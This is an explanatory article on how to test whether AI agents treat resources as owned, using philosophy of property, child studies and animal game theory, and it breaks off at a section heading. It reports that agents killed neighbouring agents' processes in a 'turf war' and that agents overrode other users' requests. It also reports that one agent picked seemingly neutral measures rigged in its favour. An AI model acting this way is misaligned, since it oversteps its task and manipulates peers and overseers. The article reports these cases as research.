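# Testing whether AI agents form concepts of ownership and entitlement over resources

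## What possession, ownership and entitlement mean, and what would show them in an AI agent

AI agents are computer programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little human supervision. They increasingly work alongside each other and share limited resources, such as disk space, computing time or money. People manage such scarcity largely through ownership, a set of shared expectations about who may use what and who has to ask first. Whether AI agents form anything comparable is an open question, and it is hard to test because an agent can hold on to a resource for many reasons unrelated to ownership.

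An AI agent can compete for a resource without having any concept of owning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and performance report for the model Claude Mythos 5, describes agents set to work on maths problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same directory, with the same files and a shared cap on requests. Many of the agents shut down their neighbours' programs and took measures to keep their own running. Anthropic found one such episode in its monitoring and labelled it a "turf war". The label suggests that each agent treated the directory as its own, but an agent with a problem to finish would also have reason to act this way simply because its neighbours were using up the shared allowance. A tester needs to distinguish these two explanations, and also to rule out an agent that merely obeys an instruction or imitates what people write about property.

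*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents working for different users in four simulated environments, including a shared budget and a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some agents overrode other users' requests. An override looks the same whether the agent failed to register the other user's claim or registered it and ignored it.

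### Three words for three relations

Possession is physical or practical control of a thing, whether or not one has a right to it. Ownership is a socially recognised right to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it, and the owner keeps this right even when not holding the thing. Entitlement is a claim that one ought to have a resource because one found it, made it, earned it or received it as a gift.

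Suppose that Anna lends Ben her bicycle for the summer. Ben possesses it, because he keeps it in his hallway and rides it every day. Anna still owns it, although she may not see it for three months. In July Ben rebuilds the gears at his own expense and tells Anna that he ought to have the bicycle until Christmas, which is a claim of entitlement. Anna remains the owner whether or not she accepts the claim.

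The same relations can hold between programs. An operator runs two agents on a coding project and gives each a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and the unit by which providers commonly charge. Agent A gets 600,000 tokens and agent B gets 400,000, but a configuration error lets B draw on both budgets. B now possesses A's tokens, in the sense that it can spend them, but A still owns them because the operator's allotment stands. The allotment establishes ownership here without any law, as social recognition does among people. If B then asks the operator for another 100,000 tokens on the ground that it found the bug holding up the project, B is claiming an entitlement. Files fit this example less neatly because one agent can copy another's file and leave the original untouched. A test with files therefore needs a conflict that copying does not solve,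 such as which version goes into the finished program.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists use, exclusion and transfer as the rights that scholars often ascribe to owners. Nancekivell, Millar and colleagues point out in *Ownership Rights* that you may drive your own car to the supermarket, race it in a demolition derby or sell it, but might face criminal charges for doing the same with a stranger's car. Ownership can also bring duties. If your shed collapses onto the neighbour's yard, you may have to pay for the damage.

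Theorists disagree about which of these rights matters most. Some hold that exclusion is the core of ownership, and others that the owner is whoever has exclusive authority to decide how a thing is used. Defenders of a "bundle of rights" view deny that any particular right is essential. This disagreement affects what a tester has to measure. If exclusion is the core, a tester need only study who excludes whom. On the bundle view, a tester has to check use, exclusion and transfer separately, and an agent might well have some of them and lack the rest.

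There is also a difference between legal ownership and the feeling that something is yours, which psychologists call psychological ownership. The encyclopedia's example is a regular visitor to a library who always sits at the same table. The visitor may come to feel that it is "their" table, but if they told a stranger to move, bystanders would be unlikely to take their side. With a book that the visitor had bought, bystanders would. An agent that guards a directory may resemble the library regular, and watching the guard alone will not settle it. One has to look at how the other agents respond to the claim. (Whether an AI agent feels anything about its holdings is a separate matter, and none of the behaviour discussed here could decide it.)

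Software engineers use "ownership" even more loosely. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent has high "ownership" of a file when it wrote most of the code in it. This is authorship, which may be a good reason for claiming a file, but a file can have a main author and no owner, meaning someone whose permission others need.

Ordinary people distinguish possession from ownership on fairly slight evidence. Blazsek and Heintz (2025), in *Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments?*, gave 307 adults one of three short stories in which a character takes an inexpensive item. In one story, Hans takes a newspaper that another passenger on a train has been reading. Some participants read that the passenger had got off and left the paper on the seat, and others that the passenger had stood up and left all his belongings behind, including the newspaper.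 Hans ends up holding the newspaper in both versions. Across the three stories, 16 per cent of participants called the taking wrong when the cues suggested the item was free to take, compared with 70 per cent when the cues suggested somebody was still using it. Asked who owned the item now, 70 per cent named the taker in the first case and 38 per cent in the second.

More than a third of participants said the taker owned the item even when the cues suggested otherwise, so some people give physical possession a lot of weight. When the item looked free, 46 of 152 participants said that the other person still owned it, but only 25 said that taking it was wrong. At least 21 people must therefore have thought that Hans, or his counterpart in another story, could take the item without becoming its owner. One weakness is that the third story concerned a book in a shop, which neither customer had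 bought, and participants could not name the shop as the owner.

Blazsek and Heintz define ownership as an exclusive right of usage, which can be as temporary as a train journey. This is narrower than the definition above because it leaves out transfer. Their main conclusion, that ownership is a relation between people about resources rather than between a person and a thing, holds under either definition. An experiment with a single agent and a single object can therefore show possession but little else.

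### Three accounts of where ownership comes from

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what underlies such judgements. The disagreement is useful to a tester because each account implies a different pattern of successes and failures.

Shaylene Nancekivell, Ori Friedman and Susan Gelman argued in 2019 that people have an intuitive, or "naive", theory of ownership. Such a theory is a set of principles, specific to ownership, that people use to explain and predict what others do with things. If they are right, a child who learns that a bicycle is Anna's should also conclude, without a separate lesson, that Anna decides who rides it. In a study of when children come to see data as property, Nancekivell et al. (2026) note that children without a coherent theory might ascribe ownership at one age and control at an entirely different one. To test an AI agent for the same coherence, a researcher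 can change only who owns a thing and see whether the agent's judgements about use, permission and sale all change accordingly.

Children's early competence supports this account to some degree. The Association for Psychological Science's *Property Values* reports that two-year-olds can already identify who owns an object, and that their own ownership claims are usually accurate. This is evidence against the idea that children learn about ownership only slowly, by watching people who already understand it. It does not show that children have a theory of ownership, because an evolved disposition could appear just as early.

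Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, proposes a disposition of that kind. He objects that an intuitive theory assumes certain ideas of possession and ownership that themselves need explaining. His "minimalist" model has two evolved systems, neither devoted to ownership. One handles competition for the possession of resources, which biologists observe in many species. The other handles cooperation for mutual benefit, as in sharing, joint work and trade. Both respond to cues in the situation, and together they produce intuitions such as "this is hers".

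On Boyer's account, people should have ownership-like intuitions wherever the right cues occur, even about things nobody would call property. He applies the model to seats on a bus and places in a queue. The account also allows one of the two systems to exist without the other. An animal that competes for possession but does not trade could defend what it holds and yield to other holders without any concept of a right. If training produced something similar in AI agents, we would expect them to guard resources and yield to other holders sensibly, but not to understand gifts or loans.

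Critics doubt that the model fits people. Friedman (2023), in *Ownership and willingness to compete for resources*, reads it as a claim that people track how strongly others are motivated to compete for a thing. He objects that so much tracking may take too much mental effort to be feasible, and that the model may predict the wrong intuitions. A thief, for example, may be more willing to fight for a stolen bicycle than its owner is, but nobody concludes that the bicycle belongs to the thief. Boyer could answer that the cooperative system deals with such cases, but then that system would provide most of the explanation. Nancekivell and Pesowski (2023), in *Ownership as an extension of self*, argue that ownership more likely grows out of the extended self, meaning that people treat their things as part of who they are. This view is harder to apply to AI agents, since it is unclear what would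 count as the self of a program that an operator can copy or restart at will.

The third account treats ownership as a cultural invention. Hobbes and Hume held versions of it, while Locke thought that ownership had natural origins. On the cultural account, societies create rules about things, pass them on and revise them. If distant societies have similar rules, it is because they found similar solutions to the same problem. The philosopher Francesco Guala gives a hypothetical example in which two communities graze their cattle on opposite banks of a river that neither can cross. When the river dries up, the next generation could graze anywhere, but each community keeps to its old side because of this history, not because of an instinct for one bank or the other. The account therefore predicts that rules vary from group to group, depend on what happened earlier and have to be learned by newcomers.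 Inheritance fits well, since some societies trace it through the father's line and others through the mother's. Boyer objects that the account is ad hoc, because one can postulate a norm to fit any intuition.

It is also possible that cultures create the rules while shared feelings limit which ones catch on. The human evidence above does not rule out this mixed position.

No one designed these accounts with AI in mind, but they suggest where to look for evidence. If ownership is largely cultural, a model trained on a large amount of human writing should be able to talk about it fluently, because the rules are in the writing. That doesn't mean the model will act on them. Anthropic's researchers argue that, for social norms in general, language models have inherited the content of human social history but do not necessarily have the dispositions that this history produced in people. Agents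 that were never trained on human text are more informative about the other side of the debate, because if they come to respect one another's holdings, they cannot have learned to do so from human culture.

### Two kinds of AI agent

Tests of ownership use two rather different kinds of agent, and the same behaviour means something different in each.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. The model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. A surrounding program gives the model a description of its task, runs the commands it writes, and returns the results so that it can choose the next step. The agent's information about its holdings is mostly in the record of these exchanges and in any files it keeps. If the operator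 wipes the record, the agent may stop treating as its own something it was defending an hour earlier. A person who forgets a bicycle at the station still owns it, so a tester should check whether an agent's claim survives the loss of the record, or at least whether other agents continue to honour it.

Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In the usual formulation it learns to maximise the expected value of

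r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Owners and rights do not appear in this sum. If an agent in a simulated orchard learns to stay away from its neighbour's trees, it does so because staying away brought a larger total during training. Researchers can start such agents from nothing in a simple world, with no human text at all.

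The two kinds overlap, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos 5 and found no clear sign of unexpected, coherent goals. Even the surprising actions were at least roughly directed at solving the task. This makes it less likely that a drive to hold territory for its own sake explains the maths episode, and more likely that the agent was trying to finish the problem. The evidence is indirect, because the review covered training rather than the episode itself, and the reviewers were not looking for ownership.

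### A scale of six levels

Observers who see that an agent kept a resource easily infer that the agent thinks it owns it. The scale below is meant to make them more careful about that inference. It is a working tool for this reference only, does not come from the literature, and has not been validated.

| Level | What the agent does | Example with token budgets and shared processors |
|---|---|---|
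| 1 | Takes a resource and keeps it | Starts a job on a free processor and does not release it |
| 2 | Defends what it holds harder than it would fight to gain the same thing | Spends 5,000 tokens to avoid losing a processor, but only 1,000 to win an identical one |
| 3 | Leaves alone what another holds, although taking it would pay | Runs short of tokens, finds another agent's budget open, and does not draw on it |
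| 4 | Objects when one agent robs another | Reports that B is spending C's tokens, with nothing to gain from the report |
| 5 | Tracks gifts, loans, sales and thefts, so that right and possession come apart | Treats tokens that C lent to B as due back to C, and tokens that C gave to B as B's |
| 6 | Claims a resource with reasons | Asks for a processor because it was first in the queue |

To take and keep a resource (level 1), an agent only needs a use for it. A badly written program that never frees the computer's memory also does this.

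Defending a resource harder than one would fight to gain it (level 2) looks more like ownership, but it can also happen because the resource is worth more to its holder. An agent halfway through a long calculation loses hours of work if another agent pushes it off the processor, while a newcomer loses only the time it spends waiting. It therefore makes sense for the agent using the processor to fight harder for it. The extra effort needs further explanation only if the tester has made the stakes equal for both agents, and even then trial-and-error training may have instilled it as a habit.

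Leaving another's holding alone (level 3) is the easiest of the three to over-interpret, because restraint looks like respect. Suppose that taking a neighbour's processor would bring an agent 10 units of benefit, but that with probability 0.6 the neighbour retaliates and the agent loses 20 units. On average, taking brings 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2 units, so an agent that cares only about its own total will leave the processor alone. In general, it will take something only if the benefit exceeds the probability of retaliation multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose the agent is then tested where retaliation is impossible and taking would benefit it. If it learned a habit of keeping away rather than the calculation behind it, it will still hold back. It then fully meets the description of level 3, but has only a learned aversion to things that lie near other agents. A standing instruction not to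 touch other agents' files would have the same effect.

Objecting to a robbery between two other agents (level 4) is harder to explain by self-interest, because the objector neither held the thing nor wanted it. Tracking loans and thefts (level 5) requires the agent to keep a record of rights that can differ from its record of who holds what. Even this does not prove much by itself. An ordinary file system stores an owner for every file, whoever has the file open, and changes the entry on command. Few people would credit it with a concept of ownership, because it cannot apply the idea to anything except files or work out who owns a thing from how it changed hands. At level 5, a tester should look for whether the agent can apply the idea to unfamiliar things and situations, which is also what one would expect on the intuitive-theory account.

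An agent can show a higher level without showing the lower ones. A language model can easily produce a well-argued claim (level 6), since human writing is full of such arguments, but the same model may still fail to leave another agent's budget alone. Agents can also use reasons as tactics. In several of Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 agents with conflicting orders for one codebase agreed to settle the matter by a performance contest, and the losers conceded what the researchers call "codebase ownership" to the winner. The losers seemed to accept that winning under agreed rules justified the claim. But in the run that Anthropic describes, the eventual winner had looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others and would probably favour its own side.

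## Predicting when respect for possession pays: contests between animals

Animals fight over food, mates and places to live, and in many species the animal that arrived first usually keeps what it has. Biologists call this the prior-residence effect. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) lists reports of it in animals ranging from sea urchins to mammals. Biologists have a mathematical theory of when an animal should leave the holder of a resource alone and when it should attack. The theory assumes nothing about what the animals understand, so a tester can apply it to AI agents without first deciding whether they have a concept of ownership.

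Evolutionary game theory is a branch of game theory, the study of situations in which the best choice depends on what others choose. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to animal fights to explain why animals of the same species seldom injure each other seriously, as Leimar and McNamara recount in *Game theory in biology* (2023). They asked what benefits the individual, whereas earlier writers had supposed that animals hold back for the good of the species. In 1976, Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker extended the approach to contests between the holder of a resource and a newcomer.

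### Hawks and Doves

Suppose that two equally strong animals meet over something worth V. Each follows one of two strategies. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury costs it C. A Dove makes threats but retreats unharmed as soon as the other attacks. (Biologists measure V and C in expected offspring. In a test with AI agents they could be points or tokens.) The average payoffs are as follows:

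- When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C, so each earns (V − C)/2.
- When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk earns V and the Dove earns 0.
- When two Doves meet, each gets the resource half the time and earns V/2.

If V is 4 and C is 10, two Hawks earn −3 each on average, and two Doves earn 2 each. A population of Doves cannot last, because a single Hawk among them earns 4 in every contest and leaves more offspring than they do. A population of Hawks cannot last either, because a lone Dove earns 0 while the Hawks average −3.

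The population therefore settles at a mixture. If p is the proportion of Hawks, a Hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p on average, and a Dove earns 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 0.4, which is V/C. At that point every animal earns an average of 1.2 per contest, well below the 2 that Doves earn among themselves, because of injuries.

### Adding a holder and a newcomer

Now suppose that one animal already holds the resource when the other arrives, and that each animal is the holder in half of its contests. This makes possible a third strategy, which Maynard Smith and Parker called Bourgeois. An animal using it fights like a Hawk when it is the holder and gives way like a Dove when it is the newcomer.

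Two Bourgeois animals never fight each other. Each gets 4 as the holder and 0 as the newcomer, for an average of 2. A Hawk that invades a Bourgeois population gets 4 as the holder, because the newcomer gives way. When the Hawk is the newcomer, the holder fights back and the Hawk averages −3, so its overall average is (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. An invading Dove gets 0 as the newcomer and 2 as the holder, because the Bourgeois newcomer it meets behaves like a Dove, so it averages 1. Both invaders do worse than the Bourgeois animals around them. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once nearly every animal has adopted it, and with these numbers Bourgeois is stable.

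Bourgeois can also spread when it starts out rare. In the mixed population of 40 per cent Hawks and 60 per cent Doves, the first Bourgeois animal earns 1.2, the same as everyone else. Once there are a few, they earn 2 when they meet each other, while Hawks earn 0.5 and Doves earn 1 against Bourgeois animals.

The result changes when the prize (V) outweighs the harm from an injury (C). Suppose V is 10 and C is 4. Bourgeois animals earn an average of 5 among themselves. An invading Hawk gets the whole 10 when it is the holder and an average of (10 − 4)/2 = 3 from fighting when it is the newcomer. It therefore earns 6.5 overall, so Hawks spread and respect for holders disappears. Once all the animals are Hawks, they earn an average of 3. They would all do better under the convention, but a Bourgeois animal among Hawks earns only 1.5.

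A newcomer facing a holder that will certainly fight can retreat and get 0, or fight and get (V − C)/2, so fighting is better only if V exceeds C. Some animal contests meet this condition. Leimar and McNamara mention newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death. At most one can inherit the colony, and a queen that gives way has no other chance to reproduce.

None of this requires an animal to work anything out. Kohli and Haslam (2017), in *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, followed the four possible strategies (always fight, never fight, fight only as holder, fight only as newcomer) with the standard equation for such populations:

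rate of change of a strategy's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

The only mechanism here is that strategies that do better than average become more common. Reinforcement learning differs in detail but also makes well-rewarded actions more frequent, so we can expect it to produce similar outcomes. These outcomes are weak evidence of understanding, since a two-line program can play Bourgeois. Such a program reaches level 2 of the six-level scale but not level 3, because its restraint involves no sacrifice. Where Bourgeois is stable, attacking a holder does not raise the attacker's expected payoff.

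### Why holders rarely give way

The fourth strategy in Kohli and Haslam's analysis is the reverse of Bourgeois. An animal using it gives way when it is the holder and attacks when it is the newcomer. In this simple game, it works exactly as well as Bourgeois. The table gives the payoffs with V = 4 and C = 10.

| Average payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove | against Bourgeois | against the reverse |
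|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| The reverse | −1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 2 |

Animals that follow the reverse convention also never fight each other, and they earn 2. A Bourgeois animal among them earns −0.5, because it fights whenever it is the holder and has only an even chance of getting the resource when it is the newcomer. The roles of holder and newcomer matter here only because both animals can tell which is which, so a rule that whoever faces the sun should retreat would work in much the same way. Kohli and Haslam confirm that both conventions are stable whenever V is positive and C is larger than V, and that always fighting is stable when C is smaller than V.

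The two conventions are far from equally common in nature. Kokko and her co-authors knew of only two species in which newcomers systematically attack and holders retreat: the social spider *Oecobius civitas* and the goldeye, a fish observed in captivity. They argue that nobody should take the theory seriously unless it can explain this imbalance.

Biologists have proposed several explanations for why animals respect possession. Maynard Smith argued that if newcomers always displaced holders, the result would be an infinite regress in which every animal was constantly on the move and none had time to breed. Others assumed that holders start with some advantage, such as a better than even chance of winning a fight. That assumption removes the puzzle but gives up the idea that possession alone can settle a contest. Alan Grafen observed that an animal with no territory may have nothing to lose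 and so every reason to attack, which if anything makes respect for possession harder to explain.

Kokko and colleagues objected that V and C are not fixed numbers. When newcomers attack often, many of them die, so the survivors face less competition for vacant territories and gain more by waiting. These deaths also make a territory more valuable to its holder, because fewer rivals are left to challenge for it. The researchers built these effects into a model, started from a population in which everybody always fights, and ran it with 1,000 random settings for death rates, the danger of fighting and how often newcomers inspect occupied territories. In 592 cases the population evolved towards full or partial respect for holders, and in 398 it went on fighting. It reached the reverse convention in only 10, although that convention is stable in this model too. In those 10 cases, holders died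 of causes other than fighting at 44 times the rate of newcomers, on average.

This explanation may not carry over to software, because it depends on newcomers dying in fights and on vacancies opening up when holders die. Agents in a simulation may not die at all, in which case the simple game applies and the reverse convention is a real possibility.

### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

The best-known test of the first-possession rule began by accident in the summer of 1976, when the zoologist Nick Davies was living in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. He noticed male speckled wood butterflies perching in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and chasing other males away. He described what followed in an interview that Sridhar published in 2018 as *Revisiting Davies 1978*.

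Davies marked several hundred butterflies with felt-tip pen. He first checked that the chases were about territory by netting the males that held sunspots. In every case, another male came down from the tree canopy, settled in the sunspot and began to defend it.

Davies then ran what could be called a role-swap test, in which he kept the original holder in the net and released it only after a newcomer had settled. The newcomer won every time, even when it had been there for only a minute or two and the original male had held the sunspot for hours. Davies, who had previously studied territorial birds, had expected the opposite. To check whether the net had weakened the captives, he released some males onto sunspots that were still empty, and they quickly took up residence again.

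In the third experiment, Davies tried to slip a second male into an occupied sunspot without the first one noticing. This was very hard, and he succeeded only five times. When the two males finally met, both had been behaving as residents, and the usual brief spiral flight turned into an escalated fight. The first-possession rule predicts this result, because each male had the cue to stand its ground. Davies later admitted that he was so absorbed in the fights that he forgot to record which male came back to the sunspot.

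Together, the results suggested that the butterflies were following a convention. Other explanations soon appeared. One was that males fly better when warmed by the sun, so the original holder would lose its advantage after a few minutes in the net. Davies doubted this because the males in the canopy were also in the sun. More seriously, other researchers did not get the same results. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting over sunspots and measured average durations of 50 and 85 seconds early in the season, whereas Davies had seen contests end within a few seconds. According to Takeuchi's *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?* (2016), a review of butterfly contests, later studies of the species also found that a holder that leaves for a while can retake its territory from a newcomer, which is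 the reverse of Davies's central finding.

Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, experimented on two populations of speckled wood butterflies to find out why residents win. They ruled out body temperature and the use of residency as an arbitrary cue. Their results suggested that the more aggressive males gradually accumulate as residents and that winning makes them more likely to win again. If so, males hold sunspots because they tend to win contests, rather than winning because they hold sunspots.

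Other work points to motivation. Leimar and McNamara cite a cage experiment in which males persisted longer in contests over a territory if they had recently met females near it, which gave them good reason to value it. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) let females choose in a large enclosure with a single sunspot. Resident males mated about twice as often as non-residents.

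The pen marks on the butterflies may also have affected who won. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that winners and losers already behaved differently before the contest, and that small artificial ornaments could affect the outcome. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* reports that males with a red dot beat males with a green one more often than not. Davies had used several colours and told Sridhar that he never checked whether they made a difference. Agents have names, avatars and positions in a list, and a tester who does not shuffle these between contests could likewise miss their effect on who wins.

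Takeuchi doubts that these are contests at all. Butterflies have no weapons, and a male may be unable to tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. On this view, each male chases the other in case it is a receptive female, and the first to give up flies off. This would look like a territorial dispute to an observer, even though neither male recognizes the other as a rival.

Davies now thinks he accepted the convention too readily. He prefers the explanation that sunspots were plentiful that summer and most males got one eventually, so a long fight was not worthwhile. In terms of the game, V was low. Leimar and McNamara similarly judge that, in animals generally, holders mostly win because they are stronger or value the resource more. This seems the safest reading of the butterfly evidence.

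One weakness in the case against conventions is that, as Kokko and colleagues point out, most researchers record who wins fights, whereas the theory is about who is willing to start one. If newcomers respect holders, there will be few fights to record. In one study of cichlid fish, the researcher excluded the 95 per cent of encounters in which the intruder simply retreated. Conversely, holders can win nearly every fight in a population where newcomers always attack, as long as the holders are stronger. In Kokko and colleagues' model, differences in strength reinforced a convention that would have existed anyway. With one choice of settings, newcomers challenged holders in about 40 per cent of encounters when all animals were equally strong and in about 23 per cent when half of them were strong fighters.

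Experiments on great tits show how to distinguish a convention from a difference in value. In the early 1980s Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed resident pairs, let replacement pairs move in and then released the original birds. This gave two pairs a claim to the same territory, much as Davies had given two butterflies a claim to the same sunspot. Their contests were longer and more often physical than those between established neighbours or between residents and ordinary intruders. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win. A pure first-possession rule doesn't explain this gradual change, which makes more sense if a territory becomes more valuable as the birds get to know it. A butterfly has little to learn about a sunspot, which moves across the woodland floor during the day. There is a fairly direct parallel in software,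 where an agent that has spent an hour working in a directory knows where everything is but gains no similar advantage from holding a particular token, because tokens are interchangeable.

### Monkeys, apes and mice

Hans Kummer and Marina Cords studied possession in long-tailed macaques around 1990. They gave a low-ranking monkey a container of food before a dominant one could get to it. The dominant monkey often left the food alone, although it could have won a fight, and it did so more readily when the subordinate could carry the container than when it was fixed in place. Strength cannot explain this restraint, but a dominant monkey also has little reason to chase a subordinate that it expects to escape with the food.

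Other monkeys seem to use similar cues. In *Recognizing and respecting claims over resources in free-ranging rhesus monkeys, Macaca mulatta* (2010), monkeys chose between two food sources while a human experimenter acted as the competitor. They respected the experimenter's claim to a food source even after he or she had let go of it, provided the experimenter stayed close and kept paying attention to it. If the experimenter touched the food but attended to something else, the monkeys no longer respected the claim. When the experimenter touched one source while standing near the other, they chose at random. All these cues concern whether someone can defend the food right now, whereas ownership is supposed to persist when the owner is looking elsewhere.

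The evidence on chimpanzees is mixed. In the wild they sometimes beg for food that another chimpanzee holds instead of taking it by force, which could reflect respect or just caution. They also show an endowment effect with food, but this concerns how much the holder values an item, not whether others leave it alone. Kanngiesser and colleagues tested respect for possession more directly in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership*. Pairs of chimpanzees or bonobos sat in separate rooms with an apparatus between them from which both could collect food. The apes could neither hold on to the food nor reach each other, so only the partner's restraint protected an ape's share. They often took their partner's food as well as their own.

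The result fits the Hawk-Dove game closely. Separating the animals reduced the cost of a fight, C, to zero, so V was certain to exceed it, and respect for possession collapsed. This is a better test of ownership than any of the contests above, because an animal that holds back here cannot be doing so out of fear. The same design would suit AI agents well.

Mice provide the clearest case of animals learning a rule about resources during an experiment. In *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit*, Choe, Byun and colleagues (2017) fitted mice with small headsets that stimulated a reward centre in the brain, then put 19 pairs in a two-armed maze. Both mice had to enter the central zone to start a round. A light then marked the left or right arm at random, and the first mouse to reach it received up to five seconds of stimulation. If the other mouse followed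 it in, the stimulation stopped for both. Each pair had 20 daily sessions of up to 40 rounds.

At first the mice competed for both arms. Over the sessions many pairs divided them, with one mouse taking the rewards on the left and the other those on the right. Of the 38 mice, 23 followed this rule more often than chance would explain, and they benefited from doing so. Pairs in which both mice followed the rule eventually played 2.26 rounds a minute, against 1.39 for pairs in which neither did, and they shared the rewards almost equally. Rule-following mice also became more tolerant. The probability that they broke the rule after their partner had broken it in the previous round fell from 0.59 early on to 0.23 by the end.

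The researchers ran two checks. In the first, they changed the set-up so that a second mouse entering the arm no longer interrupted the reward. Nearly every round then ended with both mice in the lit arm, which shows that they had kept out only because entering interrupted the reward. In the second, they paired mice that had learned to use the same side, so that at least one had to give up its usual arm. These pairs settled on a division faster than the original pairs had. They should have struggled if each mouse had learned only a habit, such as turning left, so the mice had apparently learned something more general about dividing the arms.

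Choe and colleagues regard this as a Bourgeois strategy, but it differs from the one in the game. The mice had divided the space, so a mouse that reached its partner's arm first was breaking the rule, whereas under first possession it would have been entitled to stay. The rule also might not survive higher stakes. When five further pairs did a version of the task for food pellets after a period on restricted rations, they showed aggression in 57 per cent of sessions, compared with 8 per cent for brain stimulation. Hunger was not the only difference between the two versions, since a mouse could interrupt its partner's brain stimulation but not a pellet its partner had already eaten.

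### First possession and transfer

*The continuing evolution of ownership* (Hartley, 2019) argues that even if all these animals followed a first-possession rule, this would explain rather little about people. Humans seldom keep what they take from the environment. They pass it on to their group, to a ruler or to whoever holds a contract for it, and most of what a person owns was first acquired by somebody else. In one of Hartley's examples, from the Netsilik of the Arctic, twelve of the fourteen portions of a seal go to partners chosen in childhood from outside the hunter's close relationships. In another, from the !Kung of the Kalahari, the owner of the first arrow to hit an animal distributes the meat. This person may not have been present at the hunt, because hunters regularly exchange arrows.

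Hartley therefore proposes a different game with three strategies. A Demander takes resources from others and fights those who refuse. A Resister obtains a resource from the environment and fights to keep it. A Transferrer also obtains one but hands it over on demand, and may receive some benefit in return. Let v be the value of the resource, c the cost of obtaining it, f the cost to each side of a fight, b the benefit from handing the resource over, and P the probability that a Demander wins a fight.

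A Resister that meets a Demander earns (1 − P)v − f − c. If this is positive, resisting is worthwhile and first possession survives. If it is negative, the outcome depends on b. When b is larger than c, Demanders and Transferrers coexist, and the proportion of Demanders settles at c/b. When b is smaller than c, Demanders take over, but probably only briefly, because nobody is producing anything for them to take.

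Suppose v = 10, c = 2, b = 4 and P = 0.2. If a fight costs 3, a Resister earns 8 − 3 − 2 = 3 against a Demander, and first possession holds. If better weapons raise the cost of a fight to 7, the Resister earns −1. Because b exceeds c, the population then moves to half Demanders and half Transferrers, each earning 5 on average. Hartley suggests that something like this happened when people developed tools for hunting large game. The tools also made fights within the group far more dangerous, while sharing meat helped keep alive the people who would help defend the camp.

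The model is deliberately simple, and a good deal depends on b, the benefit of transfer, which includes prestige, protection by a chief and repayment of a loan. The model does not explain how these benefits arise, and it treats them as immediate, though most come later and require trust. "Demander" covers both a thief and a creditor with a valid claim, although the difference between them is central to ownership. Hartley does not deny that first possession matters for unowned things such as wild animals or abandoned treasure.

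Still, the objection applies fairly strongly to AI agents, because they rarely come across resources that belong to nobody. Their token budgets, files and access rights come from an operator or another agent, so they usually acquire resources by transfer. A test based only on who arrived first could show that agents have a convention for settling disputes without showing whether they understand an allotment, a loan or a gift.

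### Predictions for a test with agents

The first prediction concerns V, the value of the resource, and C, the loss from a failed fight. In one condition, two agents compete for a processor worth 4 points, and the loser of any fight loses 10. In the other, the processor is worth 10 points and the loser loses 4. Agents that have learned from their own rewards should avoid fights by some convention in the first condition and attack holders in the second, once they have enough experience of each for old habits to fade. An agent that obeys a standing instruction to leave other agents' jobs alone, or that imitates what people write about property, should behave much the same in both. If respect for possession disappears at about V = C, it was probably only a way of avoiding losses. Respect that persists when V exceeds C is interesting but ambiguous, because instructions or imitation could also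 produce it.

The other three predictions distinguish a convention from the two rival explanations in the butterfly dispute. All three assume that losing a fight is harmful enough to make a convention worthwhile.

| What the tester does | If agents follow a first-possession rule | If the stronger agent wins | If the agent that values the resource more wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both agents the same model, tools and budget | The holder still wins | Each wins about half the time | The agent with more unfinished work at stake wins |
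| Pauses the holder, lets the other agent take over, then resumes the first | The new holder wins at once | The same agent wins before and after the swap | The new holder wins more often the longer it has used the resource |
| Leads both agents to believe that they were there first | Both stand their ground, and fights become longer and costlier | The stronger agent wins as before | The agent with more at stake persists longer |

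Equal strength is easier to arrange with software than with butterflies, because a tester can run two copies of the same program. Making the resource equally valuable to both agents takes more care. The tester should either save the holder's progress or give the newcomer a half-finished calculation too. For the last row, each agent could receive a log showing that its own job started first. Davies created this condition only five times and did not record the winners, but a tester can repeat it hundreds of times and log everything.

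In all of these tests, the log should include every time an agent noticed that a resource was occupied and moved on, because a count of fights alone would miss most of the evidence for respect. The tester should also look for the reverse convention, in which agents reliably surrender whatever they hold to the next arrival. Trained agents that do this have learned an orderly rule about possession, but the rule doesn't protect the holder.

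## Borrowing tests from research on children

Animal contests do not involve gifts or loans, but psychologists have studied both in children, often using only two dolls and a toy. Young children cannot define ownership, so the experiments rely on the children's behavior or on simple questions such as who can take the toy home. Many of the experiments are therefore easy to adapt for AI agents.

### Toddlers and their toys

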